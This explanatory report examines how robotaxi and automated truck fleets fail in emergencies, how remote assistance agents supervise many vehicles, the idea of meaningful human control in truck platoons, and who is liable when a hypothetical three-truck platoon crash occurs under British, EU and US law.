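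The crash record is a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road on an ordinary day, but it provides little evidence of how a fleet will behave in a disaster. A city can keep the everyday service and still protect itself in a disaster, since an operator can withdraw its cars when trouble starts. Withdrawing them becomes harder as more people depend on them. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers mass dependence on automated vehicles, lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

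In July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had championed Waymo's expansion, asked the state to make companies "prove it before you deploy it" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). A company would have to show that it can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute cars during an emergency, share live data with local agencies, and handle a surge in traffic and demand (News Anyway, 2026, *San Francisco AV Regulations*).

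The last of these is the hardest to test, because a company can't cut power to a third of a city for a trial. It could still simulate a surge in requests and measure how long the last car waits. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco's agencies also want companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to disclose where and for how long their cars stop.

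California's cities can't impose any of this themselves. The state's motor vehicle department and utilities commission have full authority over driverless cars, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), and a city can't approve, refuse or adapt a service on its own streets. During the December blackout, Lurie had to ask Waymo's chief executive to remove the cars. A month later, Waymo told the utilities commission in a filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. That claim was already hard to accept because a Waymo car had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and the events of July made it less credible.

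## How people supervise many vehicles at once

Waymo and other companies that run robotaxis or driverless trucks employ remote assistance agents. One agent can serve many vehicles because most need no help at any given moment. The arrangement fails when the vehicles all need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco in December 2025.

### How a vehicle gets advice

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies wrote in reply to questions Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked in February 2026. Aurora's driverless trucks request help in situations such as unusual road closures. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote agent's reply to the advice a dispatcher gives a human trucker. The truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If no reply comes, it makes a safe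 manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Motional's cars usually stop or slow right down before requesting help from a remote agent. The car sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something is in the way.

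Waymo's software matches each car's request for help with a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of task, so agents don't watch particular cars. The tasks range in difficulty from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool. Meanwhile the car keeps working on the problem, and according to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of such problems before an agent answers. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. After a Waymo car hit a school pupil in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

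Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That amounts to 11,760 agent-hours a week, during which the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Even if agents never pause, the average ride can take up no more than about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. That is far too little for agents to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for several short questions per trip.

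The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, so a round trip takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds makes little difference to an agent giving advice, who needs several seconds to study the scene and reply, but it would matter much more to someone steering the car remotely.

### Seven companies' answers

Markey's staff compared the letters, along with answers to follow-up questions, in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

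| Company | Where its agents work | One-way delay | Can a person drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
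| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad | No, but agents can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla's agents can take over a car only when it is stationary or barely moving. They do this to get it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo's tool is for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder, and by February the company had used it only in training.

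The report criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo responds that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. No federal standard covers these practices or agents' working hours, which vary by company. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than 7 hours a day, excluding breaks, and rest for 10 minutes after every 75 minutes of work.

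All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead people because the cars settle most questions alone. Publishing the number of answered requests as well would address that concern. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

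### The school bus in Austin

All the companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), casts doubt on that claim.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so the law required traffic to wait. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

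In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but the agent was in the United States, so a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. A month earlier, after similar incidents, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, but the update had not solved the problem.

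The case also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance, because a car's ability to reject advice protects people best when the car already has the information it needs. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car had requested the answer to a factual question that its own system had not resolved, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

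One remedy would be to require a second agent's agreement before a car passes a possible school bus, since an unnecessary wait does far less harm than wrongly driving on. But this would double the staff time for each such question, and so reduce the number of cars a given team can support.

### How many cars one person can help

Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate that number with a formula called fan-out:

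fan-out = N/I + 1

N is the time a machine runs unattended, and I is the time each intervention takes. If a car drives for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute to answer, one agent can support 30/1 + 1 = 31 cars. While the agent helps one car, the other 30 drive on. By the time the agent has helped each of them, the first car needs help again. If every request needed two agents, the value of I would double to 2 minutes of staff time and the number of cars per agent would fall to 16.

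Waymo treats its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but its published totals work out to about 43 cars per agent. If an average intervention takes 30 seconds, the agents can keep up only if each car runs for at least 21 minutes between requests. The true requirement is lower because some cars are always parked or charging.

The formula assumes that the cars take turns, but real requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others. In a standard queueing model with an average intervention of 1 minute, cars wait an average of 9 minutes for a single agent who is busy 90% of the time. If 70 equally busy agents share one queue, the average wait is less than 3 seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. A common pool like Waymo's therefore handles unrelated problems very efficiently.

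It provides no such protection when the problems have a common cause. Suppose all 3,000 cars request help at once and each request takes a minute. With 70 agents, the last cars would wait about 42 minutes. To start on every request within a minute, the company would need 1,500 agents, more than 20 times as many as it has on duty. In the formula, N is zero for cars that can't continue without an answer, so fan-out falls to 1, or one person per car.

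Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Offering fewer rides stops the problem from growing, but the cars already on the street still need answers. It is more promising to let one answer serve many cars, as Waymo now does when it marks a whole area as without power. But a wrong answer for a whole area could affect hundreds of cars, whereas the one in Austin affected a single car.

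Fan-out also measures only time. By that measure, a quick wrong answer is better than a slow right one.

### What counts as control

Having enough people on duty doesn't guarantee that they control anything. Philosophers and lawyers debating autonomous weapons developed a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) applies the version by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions.

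The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. These range from a driver's immediate intention to brake, to a plan to reach a port on time, to a society's view that children's safety matters more than a quick journey. The people whose reasons count include drivers, but also designers, managers and legislators, who may be nowhere near the controls. The "system" includes the people and the road as well as the machine.

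The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. If nobody meets this condition, a serious accident can leave a responsibility gap, in which no one can reasonably be blamed.

Under this theory, a fully automated vehicle can be under human control even though nobody steers it. Calvert and colleagues use truck platoons to show that a vehicle can also fall short of human control with a trained driver at the wheel.

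### The driver of the second truck

In most countries, each driver is responsible for their own vehicle, even when it is a truck automatically following another in a platoon. The following driver mostly sees the back of the truck ahead. Some platoons keep gaps of less than a second, close to a person's basic reaction time. If the lead truck brakes hard, the following driver cannot judge how hard and respond in time, so the automatic system and the lead driver are effectively in control in such an emergency.

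In Calvert and colleagues' main example, three trucks in a platoon approach roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver expects the system to change lanes, realises late that it may not have detected the roadworks, and swerves into the open lane. The swerve is too sharp for the second truck's system to copy safely, so it hands control to its driver. That driver has 1.5 seconds to react, with 30 metres left at 20 metres per second. The truck crashes into the roadworks, and the third truck follows.

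The case is hypothetical, but the researchers compare it with measured reaction times. In a simulator experiment with 22 professional truck drivers, those monitoring the system took 2 to 3 seconds on average to take back control, and those who weren't took more than 5. They needed more than 10 seconds to become fully engaged in driving again. Other studies of automated vehicles found an average of about 6 seconds, with some drivers needing more than 20. At 20 metres per second, a truck covers 120 metres in 6 seconds.

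The second driver in the example was paying attention and did nothing wrong. According to Calvert and colleagues, the platoon still broadly satisfied the tracking condition, since it was following the route its drivers and owners wanted. It failed the tracing condition because the lead driver had misunderstood what the system could do, the following drivers had no time to act, and the designers had not designed the system for such a swerve. Somebody or something was operating each truck at every moment, but even before the roadworks came into view, no person was in a position to prevent the crash.

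In their other example, tracking fails. The lead driver in a convoy of five trucks takes an earlier exit than planned, hoping to avoid road closures. Some of the following drivers notice, take back the steering and reach the port on time. The rest follow the leader into a suburb, and the company blames all the drivers who arrived late. But the system was designed to respond to the leader's choice of route and gave the others little chance to insist on the agreed one. The researchers conclude that it may be unreasonable to hold someone responsible in name when there is an obvious gap in that person's control.

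The same reasoning applies to remote assistance. An agent who answers one car's question for a few seconds, and then gets another car from the pool, may understand the first car's situation well but cannot notice that 50 cars are blocking one another. To meet the tracing condition for the whole fleet, a company needs someone who knows how the cars behave together and has the authority to change that behaviour, for example by withdrawing them.

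### Whether anyone can measure it

A common objection is that the standard is too vague to enforce. People disagree about which reasons are relevant, and the theory has no threshold for how closely a system must follow them. A regulator might declare that control was missing whenever something went wrong.

Dong's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluation of MHC in CACC Platooning under Disturbance Scenarios*, used data from a road test of vehicles with cooperative cruise control. Dong assumed that drivers want a comfortable, safe and steady journey, and scored the platoon on comfort, safety and local stability, meaning how well each vehicle copes with changes in the movement of the one ahead. Dong then compared the scores before, during and after disturbances. Tracking worsened to varying degrees during the disturbances and could recover afterwards.

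This shows that researchers can quantify the tracking condition, but only for the reasons they choose to score. A platoon that drove smoothly to the wrong suburb would still score well. Dong also left out the tracing condition, which matters more in the roadworks example.

Parts of that condition seem easier to measure than the objection implies. If a design gives a driver 1.5 seconds to take over and attentive professionals need 2 to 3 seconds, the driver can't be the person in control, even if the manual assigns them that role. For a remote centre, a regulator could measure how often agents answer test questions wrongly and how they cope with a simulated surge. These tests would not settle every dispute about human reasons, but they could identify arrangements where the responsible person has no realistic chance to act.

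### Rules for one vehicle and rules for a fleet

Existing and proposed rules deal much more thoroughly with the individual vehicle, and the person helping it, than with the fleet. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead. This gives legal force to what the American companies only promise. But the duties apply to each vehicle separately, and the law doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise, so a company that complies on an ordinary day could still be overwhelmed in a blackout.

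California's rules come closer to covering the whole fleet. The state already had training requirements for remote operators, which Zoox mentions in its letter. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to cite a company over its driverless cars, and companies must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). A state law that took effect at the same time lets emergency officials mark an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid it. This law controls where the cars go, not how many people are available to help them, and a car stuck waiting for an answer may be unable to leave or avoid the area.

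Representative Kevin Mullin's federal bill, which Maxwell describes, would set national standards for marking off emergency areas and require a 24-hour hotline. Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a separate bill on remote assistance, which would set standards for agents' location and qualifications and for the delay between agent and vehicle, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The announced topics do not include the number of agents per vehicle, although the reports might reveal it.

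Another of Markey's bills, the AV Safety Data Act, may be more useful for fleets even though it isn't about remote assistance. It would make companies report the miles they drive and their unplanned stoppages, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If the reports included times and places, anyone could check whether a company's cars tend to stop together. The federal road safety regulator is updating its guidance for the first time since 2017 and has asked for comments on subjects including remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

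The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems deals mainly with approving a type of system before sale. The manufacturer must make a documented case that the system is safe, maintain a process for managing safety, and monitor vehicles in use. Monitoring can reveal a fault that many vehicles share, so the regulation covers more than individual cars. But it leaves how a taxi company staffs its remote centre to national or local rules.

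The November 2026 version of a bill in Washington, DC, would let a city agency set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles. At Waymo's overall ratio, 200 cars would have about five agents. The cap would not shorten waits during a surge, but far fewer cars would be blocking the streets.

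A fixed ratio of agents to cars is easy to check, but it would soon be out of date as cars became able to drive for longer without help. It could also provide more than enough agents on a normal evening but far too few in an emergency. A rule would deal with the danger more directly if it limited how long any car may wait in a traffic lane when a large share of the fleet needs help. Companies could comply by hiring more agents, designing cars that request help less often, or keeping fewer cars on the road.

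## Who is liable when a group of machines causes harm

Staffing rules and emergency powers may prevent some of the harm that groups of vehicles cause, but somebody has to pay for the crashes that still happen. After a crash between two human drivers, a court can look for the one who drove badly, but when machines act on one another's messages, each may have worked as its designers intended.

### Three trucks and a broken-down car

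In this hypothetical crash, a car has broken down in one lane of a motorway, just beyond a bend. Three automated trucks of different makes are approaching as a platoon at 80 kilometres an hour, 33 metres apart. Each belongs to a different haulier, and nobody is aboard.

A roadside unit detects the car and sends a warning two seconds later, the longest delay its specification allows. The first truck receives the warning and changes lane, and the second follows. Their trailers block the roadside signal from reaching the third truck, so the second truck relays the warning. The relayed position is wrong by 3 metres, an error the platooning standard permits, and places the car in the next lane, so the third truck stays in its lane. By the time the second truck has moved out of the way, the third is 40 metres from the car. It needs 52 metres to stop, assuming the brakes take half a second to act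 and then slow it at 6 metres per second squared. It hits the car at about 44 kilometres an hour and injures the driver.

| Possible defendant | Part in the crash | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Road authority | Its warning came late | The delay was within the specification |
| Maker of the roadside unit | It designed the delay | The authority accepted the design |
| Maker of the second truck | Its truck relayed the wrong position | The standard allows the error |
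| Maker of the third truck | Its truck relied on the relay and followed too closely to stop | The message was valid and the gap was normal |
| Hauliers | They let their trucks join the platoon | They couldn't have known of the weakness |
| Body that wrote the standard | Its tolerance is too wide to tell lanes apart | It sold nothing and its standard is voluntary |
| Credential provider | Its certificate led the third truck to accept the message | The certificate was correct |

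### Fault, defect and causation

In a claim based on fault, the injured driver has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Meeting a specification is good evidence of care but not proof, because the specification itself may have been set carelessly. A motorway lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so a position tolerance of 3 metres looks hard to defend if trucks use the position to choose a lane.

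In a product defect claim, the driver has to show that a truck or roadside unit was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or that a safer design was available. The maker may be liable even if its engineers were careful, because the claim concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct.

Either way, the driver also has to prove causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the fault or defect. In this crash, several things pass the test. If the warning had come two seconds earlier, the first two trucks would have changed lane 44 metres sooner, and the third would have had 84 metres to stop. If the relayed position had been correct, the third truck would have changed lane as well. Another 13 metres of following distance would also have prevented the crash.

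An injured person can usually still claim compensation when the harm has several causes. Under joint and several liability, each party that is legally responsible for the same harm owes the injured person the full amount. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. The injured person doesn't have to sue everyone, and the risk that one party is bankrupt falls on the others.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

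Under the law as written, the injured driver would do best in Britain. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer of an automated vehicle liable when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The driver doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that a truck was defective. The insurer is liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident, so the third truck's insurer couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that the warning was late. The second truck's insurer would probably be liable too.

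The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the driver. The argument over lane positions and late warnings still takes place, but between companies that can afford experts. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, explains why Parliament didn't leave victims to sue manufacturers. Victims might not know which company in a corporate group was responsible, and might struggle to collect from one based abroad. Product liability claims in Britain are also expensive and seldom succeed. When an insurer can't recover its money, however, people who pay British premiums bear the cost of a foreign company's mistake.

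The Act covers only vehicles on an official list, and only while nobody needs to monitor them. If each truck had carried a driver who had to monitor the road, the injured person would have no claim under the Act. Goudkamp criticises this rule because a defect could be the sole cause of a crash that the person monitoring had no chance to prevent. The victim would then have no claim against that person either, because they were not at fault. Drivers in the following trucks of a platoon can easily be unable to prevent such a crash.

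If a human driver at the front of a platoon sets the speed and direction of the trucks behind, an insurer could also argue that an individual was controlling those trucks, so they weren't driving themselves.

The Act also handles shared blame awkwardly. If the car's driver had stopped without switching on the hazard lights, a court could reduce the compensation. The court would have to set the reduction by imagining the same claim against somebody other than the insurer, whom the Act doesn't identify. Goudkamp suggests imagining a human who drove as the vehicle did. That works for one vehicle, but in the platoon it is unclear whether to imagine a human driving the third truck or one relaying the message from the second.

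The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds two organisations to this arrangement. An authorised self-driving entity will have general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody aboard is in charge. Both must have good repute and enough money. Each of the three trucks would have its own self-driving entity, but the Act doesn't require one for the platoon as a whole. The government could address this when it authorises vehicles, since it can attach conditions and must assess a vehicle for the circumstances in which it will travel. It could refuse to approve a truck for platooning with other makes until somebody had tested the combination.

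Most of this is not yet in operation. The insurer rule has been law since April 2021, but in May 2026 the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still listed no vehicles, so the rule did not apply to any. Under the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a successful applicant's vehicles go on the list. The applicant must have insurance that covers liability under the 2018 Act.

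The part of the 2024 Act that creates self-driving entities and licensed operators was not yet in force in June 2026. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, but they don't help someone hit by a truck. The government plans to bring in the rest in late 2027. It can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which was still in draft in October, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

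### The European Union: software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two trucks in one platoon could fall under different laws. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured driver there generally couldn't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

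The directive treats software as a product, whether it is installed in a truck or downloaded later. It also covers a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The messages that trucks exchange to stay in a platoon seem to fit that definition. A roadside warning fits less well, because a truck can drive without one.

The most useful provision for this crash requires a court, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Satellite position errors of a few metres are foreseeable, so the third truck's maker would find it hard to argue that its truck was safe provided every message was accurate. Following a voluntary industry standard is no defence either, because compliance excuses a maker only if a legal requirement caused the defect.

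A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. Chen and colleagues propose going further and making manufacturers disprove both the defect and the causal link from the start, as Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues describe in *A Review of Legal Considerations and Liability Allocation in Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

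Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what they owe the victim. The driver could therefore recover full compensation from the two truck makers even if the road authority's delay contributed to the crash. A claim against the authority would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

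The driver might not begin with a product claim, because vehicle owners must carry insurance and some countries make them liable without fault. In Germany, for example, the registered keeper of a vehicle generally has to compensate people it injures, even if nobody drove badly.

### The United States: the state matters

American accident claims mostly fall under state law. A truck maker can't defeat a claim simply by showing that it met federal safety standards, because federal law expressly preserves liability despite compliance. The injured driver could argue that the third truck's design was defective because it treated the car's uncertain position as exact, and that a safer truck would have slowed down whenever the car might have been in its lane.

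The suppliers could rely on a long-standing rule that protects the maker of a sound component from liability for a badly designed finished product, unless the maker was substantially involved in the design. That rule is meant for products that a manufacturer assembles and is liable for. The trucks formed this platoon on the road, so no manufacturer assembled it.

How much the driver receives may depend heavily on the state. *A Survey of Legal Issues Arising from the Deployment of Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (Crane, Logue and Pilz, 2017) distinguishes five versions of the rules on shared liability. Suppose the driver has lost $300,000 in earnings and medical costs and is entitled to another $100,000 for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to the road authority, 40% to the maker of the second truck and 30% to the maker of the third. The second truck's maker is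 bankrupt.

| Rule | What the driver receives |
|---|---|
| Each party owes the full amount | $400,000 |
| Each party owes only its own share | $240,000 |
| The solvent parties divide the missing share | $400,000 |
| Only a party with more than half the responsibility owes the full amount | $240,000 |
| Each owes all the financial loss but only its share of the pain and suffering | $360,000 |

Arizona generally uses the second rule, Texas the fourth and California the fifth, though each has exceptions. The more parties share the blame for a crash, the less likely any one of them is to bear more than half of it. In a state like Texas, network crashes could therefore leave victims worse off than ordinary crashes would.

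California's new police citations for driverless cars, called notices of noncompliance, address the lack of a driver to ticket, but they don't decide who pays for injuries. They are also better suited to a single robotaxi that runs a red light than to three trucks that together cause harm while each follows its specifications. The federal bills from Senator Markey and Representative Mullin don't set national rules on compensation.

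### Those who send warnings and vouch for senders

The road authority has a good argument that it only tried to help, since the trucks would have had no warning without the roadside unit. Courts are often reluctant to penalise a public body for giving too little help. In 2004, Britain's highest court rejected a claim from a driver who had crashed just beyond the crest of a hill, where the council had not painted a "slow" marking on the road. An authority is in a weaker position if it creates a hidden danger. It may have done so here if haulage firms relied on the unit when setting their following distances, because an unreliable warning could then be more dangerous than none.

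In America, governments also have immunities, which often protect policy and design decisions more than careless maintenance. The authority might be immune if it had saved money by choosing a unit with a two-second delay, but not if the delay came from a fault it had ignored for months.

Of all the defendants, the body that wrote the platooning standard may have done the most to cause the crash, even though it built and sold nothing. American courts have disagreed about whether such bodies owe a duty to the public. In 1996, New Jersey's supreme court upheld a verdict against a blood bank association in the case of a patient who contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association had not recommended a screening test for donated blood. A similar argument could apply to a standard that allows position errors nearly as wide as a lane, especially if the body knew how trucks would use the position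 data.

The credential provider has the strongest defence because its certificate correctly confirmed that the message came from approved equipment. That defence would be weaker if the provider had known for weeks that the second truck was sending incorrect positions and had failed to revoke the certificates. Even then, its contracts might limit what it owes.

These defences matter even in Britain, where the insurer pays the injured driver regardless. The insurer can recover only from parties that were liable to the driver. If the authority and the standards body owed the driver no duty, the insurer can't recover from them, however much they did to cause the crash.

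### Outcomes so far

No court decision or public settlement appears to have depended on a message between vehicles. This is unsurprising because few vehicles exchange such messages, and most of those that do use them only to warn their drivers.

One of the closest examples of a liability ruling after a group failure came after Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan one evening. The driver of a Tank 300, a Chinese off-road vehicle, hit one of them on an elevated road, and the authorities later ruled that liability was shared, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault*. The article doesn't give the shares or the reasoning, so the ruling is a weak guide to other cases. It does suggest that a human driver may have to pay for part of the damage even when a robotaxi stops where no one expects it. There is no sign that the ruling took the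 many other stopped robotaxis into account.

In Britain, it might be unclear whether the insurer rule covers such a crash. Goudkamp thinks a dangerously parked automated vehicle would fall outside the 2018 Act because it isn't operating, even if it had parked itself. A robotaxi that has stopped in a live lane with its system still running is arguably driving itself, but an insurer would have a reason to dispute that.

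American juries can already divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and the company that made the car's software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The car had hit a parked vehicle while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with her family. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the employee behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

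Some researchers call a person in that employee's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The Uber employee is a debatable example because investigators found that she had been watching a video. But in experiments that Roussou and colleagues review, people still assigned a good deal of responsibility to a human who failed to step in, even when the car was mainly in control. A driver in the third truck could expect to be judged similarly.

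### The records behind a claim

To prove how the platoon crash happened, an investigator would need records from several organisations:

- The road authority has the times at which the roadside unit detected the car and sent the warning.
- The second truck's maker or haulier has the message the truck received and the one it passed on.
- The third truck's maker has the readings from its sensors, the reason it stayed in lane and the moment it braked.
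- All three truck makers know which software their trucks were running.
- The hauliers have the maintenance records.

The clocks used to timestamp these records must also agree. At 80 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 11 metres in half a second, almost the whole distance by which the third truck failed to stop. If the clocks disagree by that much, an investigator might read the same records as evidence that either the warning or the brakes were at fault.

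An ordinary event data recorder mainly stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings, so it is little help with messages. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* lists what insurers would want after a crash involving one automated vehicle, including whether the system was engaged, what the sensors detected and whether software updates had been installed. Investigating a platoon crash also requires the messages between vehicles, preferably from both sender and receiver. If the second truck logged the right position but the third logged the wrong one, the error arose in transmission or decoding.

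Maintenance records can change who is responsible. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a truck that leaves its depot with a muddy sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle properly. If mud had delayed the third truck's detection of the car, its haulier would bear much more responsibility.

Pseudonym certificates make the sender harder to trace when it is a passing vehicle outside the platoon. The misbehaviour authority can have the certificates of faulty equipment revoked, but the designers didn't build the system to help injured people identify whom to sue.

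The 2018 Act contains no rules on what data a vehicle must keep or share. The 2024 Act allows the government to make self-driving entities and licensed operators share data with insurers. This power doesn't cover a road authority's logs, so in the platoon crash it wouldn't give insurers the data on how the chain of events began. In September, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still described access to data as one of the most significant open issues. Companies in the British pilot scheme must report certain incidents, including collisions, within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days, but those reports go to the government.

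A court can order a company to hand over records, but the claimant has to know what to ask for. In the Miami case, Tesla said it couldn't find important crash data, which an expert working for the victims then recovered from the car's computer. An injured person without an expensive legal team probably wouldn't have obtained that data.

Wunderlich proposes that vehicles record their agreed plan on a shared ledger. After a failure, software would compare the plan with what each vehicle did, and any vehicle that had departed from the plan or supplied faulty sensor data could bear the cost. This would settle simple cases quickly. In the platoon crash, however, the most visible departure is that the third truck stayed in its lane, while the second truck's error was within the permitted tolerance. An automatic rule could easily charge the third truck, even though it had received the wrong information.

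### Whether networks leave a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose makers can't predict or control what they do. Networks seem to widen the gap. In the platoon crash, nobody meant harm and every part met its specification. The danger arose only from how the parts combined, so each engineer could truthfully say that the crash was not a foreseeable result of their own work.

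The usual reply is that the law has long dealt with harm that has several causes. Strict liability doesn't require anyone to be at fault, compulsory insurance normally ensures there is money to pay the victim, and companies can agree in advance how to divide the cost.

This is mostly right about compensation. The injured driver would be paid in Britain if the trucks were on the list, and would have a good chance of being paid in the European Union. Compensation is less certain in America, more because of state rules on dividing liability than because of anything specific to networks.

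Liability law works less well for harm without a crash. When stopped robotaxis block a street, hundreds of people may lose an hour each, but the British insurer rule covers only injury, death and damage to property. Few people would sue over a lost hour under any law. A patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late would have a more serious claim, but would have to prove that the delay made the injury worse. Fleets can therefore cause a lot of harm in total without anyone recovering compensation, because the individual losses are too small or too hard to prove.

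Compensation also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problem. If the third truck's insurer pays and raises its premiums, the 3-metre tolerance stays in the standard. Proof that each vehicle obeyed the rules wouldn't help either. Roussou and colleagues describe a proposal to write traffic law in formal logic, so that a mathematical proof could show that a car had complied and perhaps clear it in court. If the specifications were also written in formal logic, all three trucks might be shown to comply, and the same crash could happen again.

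Railways have a practical solution. Kemp (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles – who will be liable for accidents?*, distinguishes a design authority, which is responsible for one part, from a system authority, which is responsible for how the parts work together. When Seoul built two metro lines in the 1980s, different companies supplied the trains, signals, power and telecommunications, and the operator appointed one of them to make sure that everything worked together safely. The platoon has a design authority for each truck and for the roadside unit, but no system authority.

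The law could make a single organisation responsible for everything that goes wrong in a platoon, which Roussou and colleagues call enterprise liability. This would be simple for victims and would give that organisation a strong reason to test different makes of vehicle together. The risks are higher insurance costs and less innovation. In a model they cite, placing more liability on manufacturers increased spending on safety but raised vehicle prices, which could slow adoption.

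For platoons, requiring an organisation to accept responsibility for the group seems worth the drawbacks. Trucks join by exchanging requests, so a truck could refuse to join any platoon for which no organisation has accepted responsibility. Ordinary traffic is harder, because cars that react to one another on a public road never agree to become a group. The road authority is the natural candidate to take responsibility for them, but it does not control the software in the cars.
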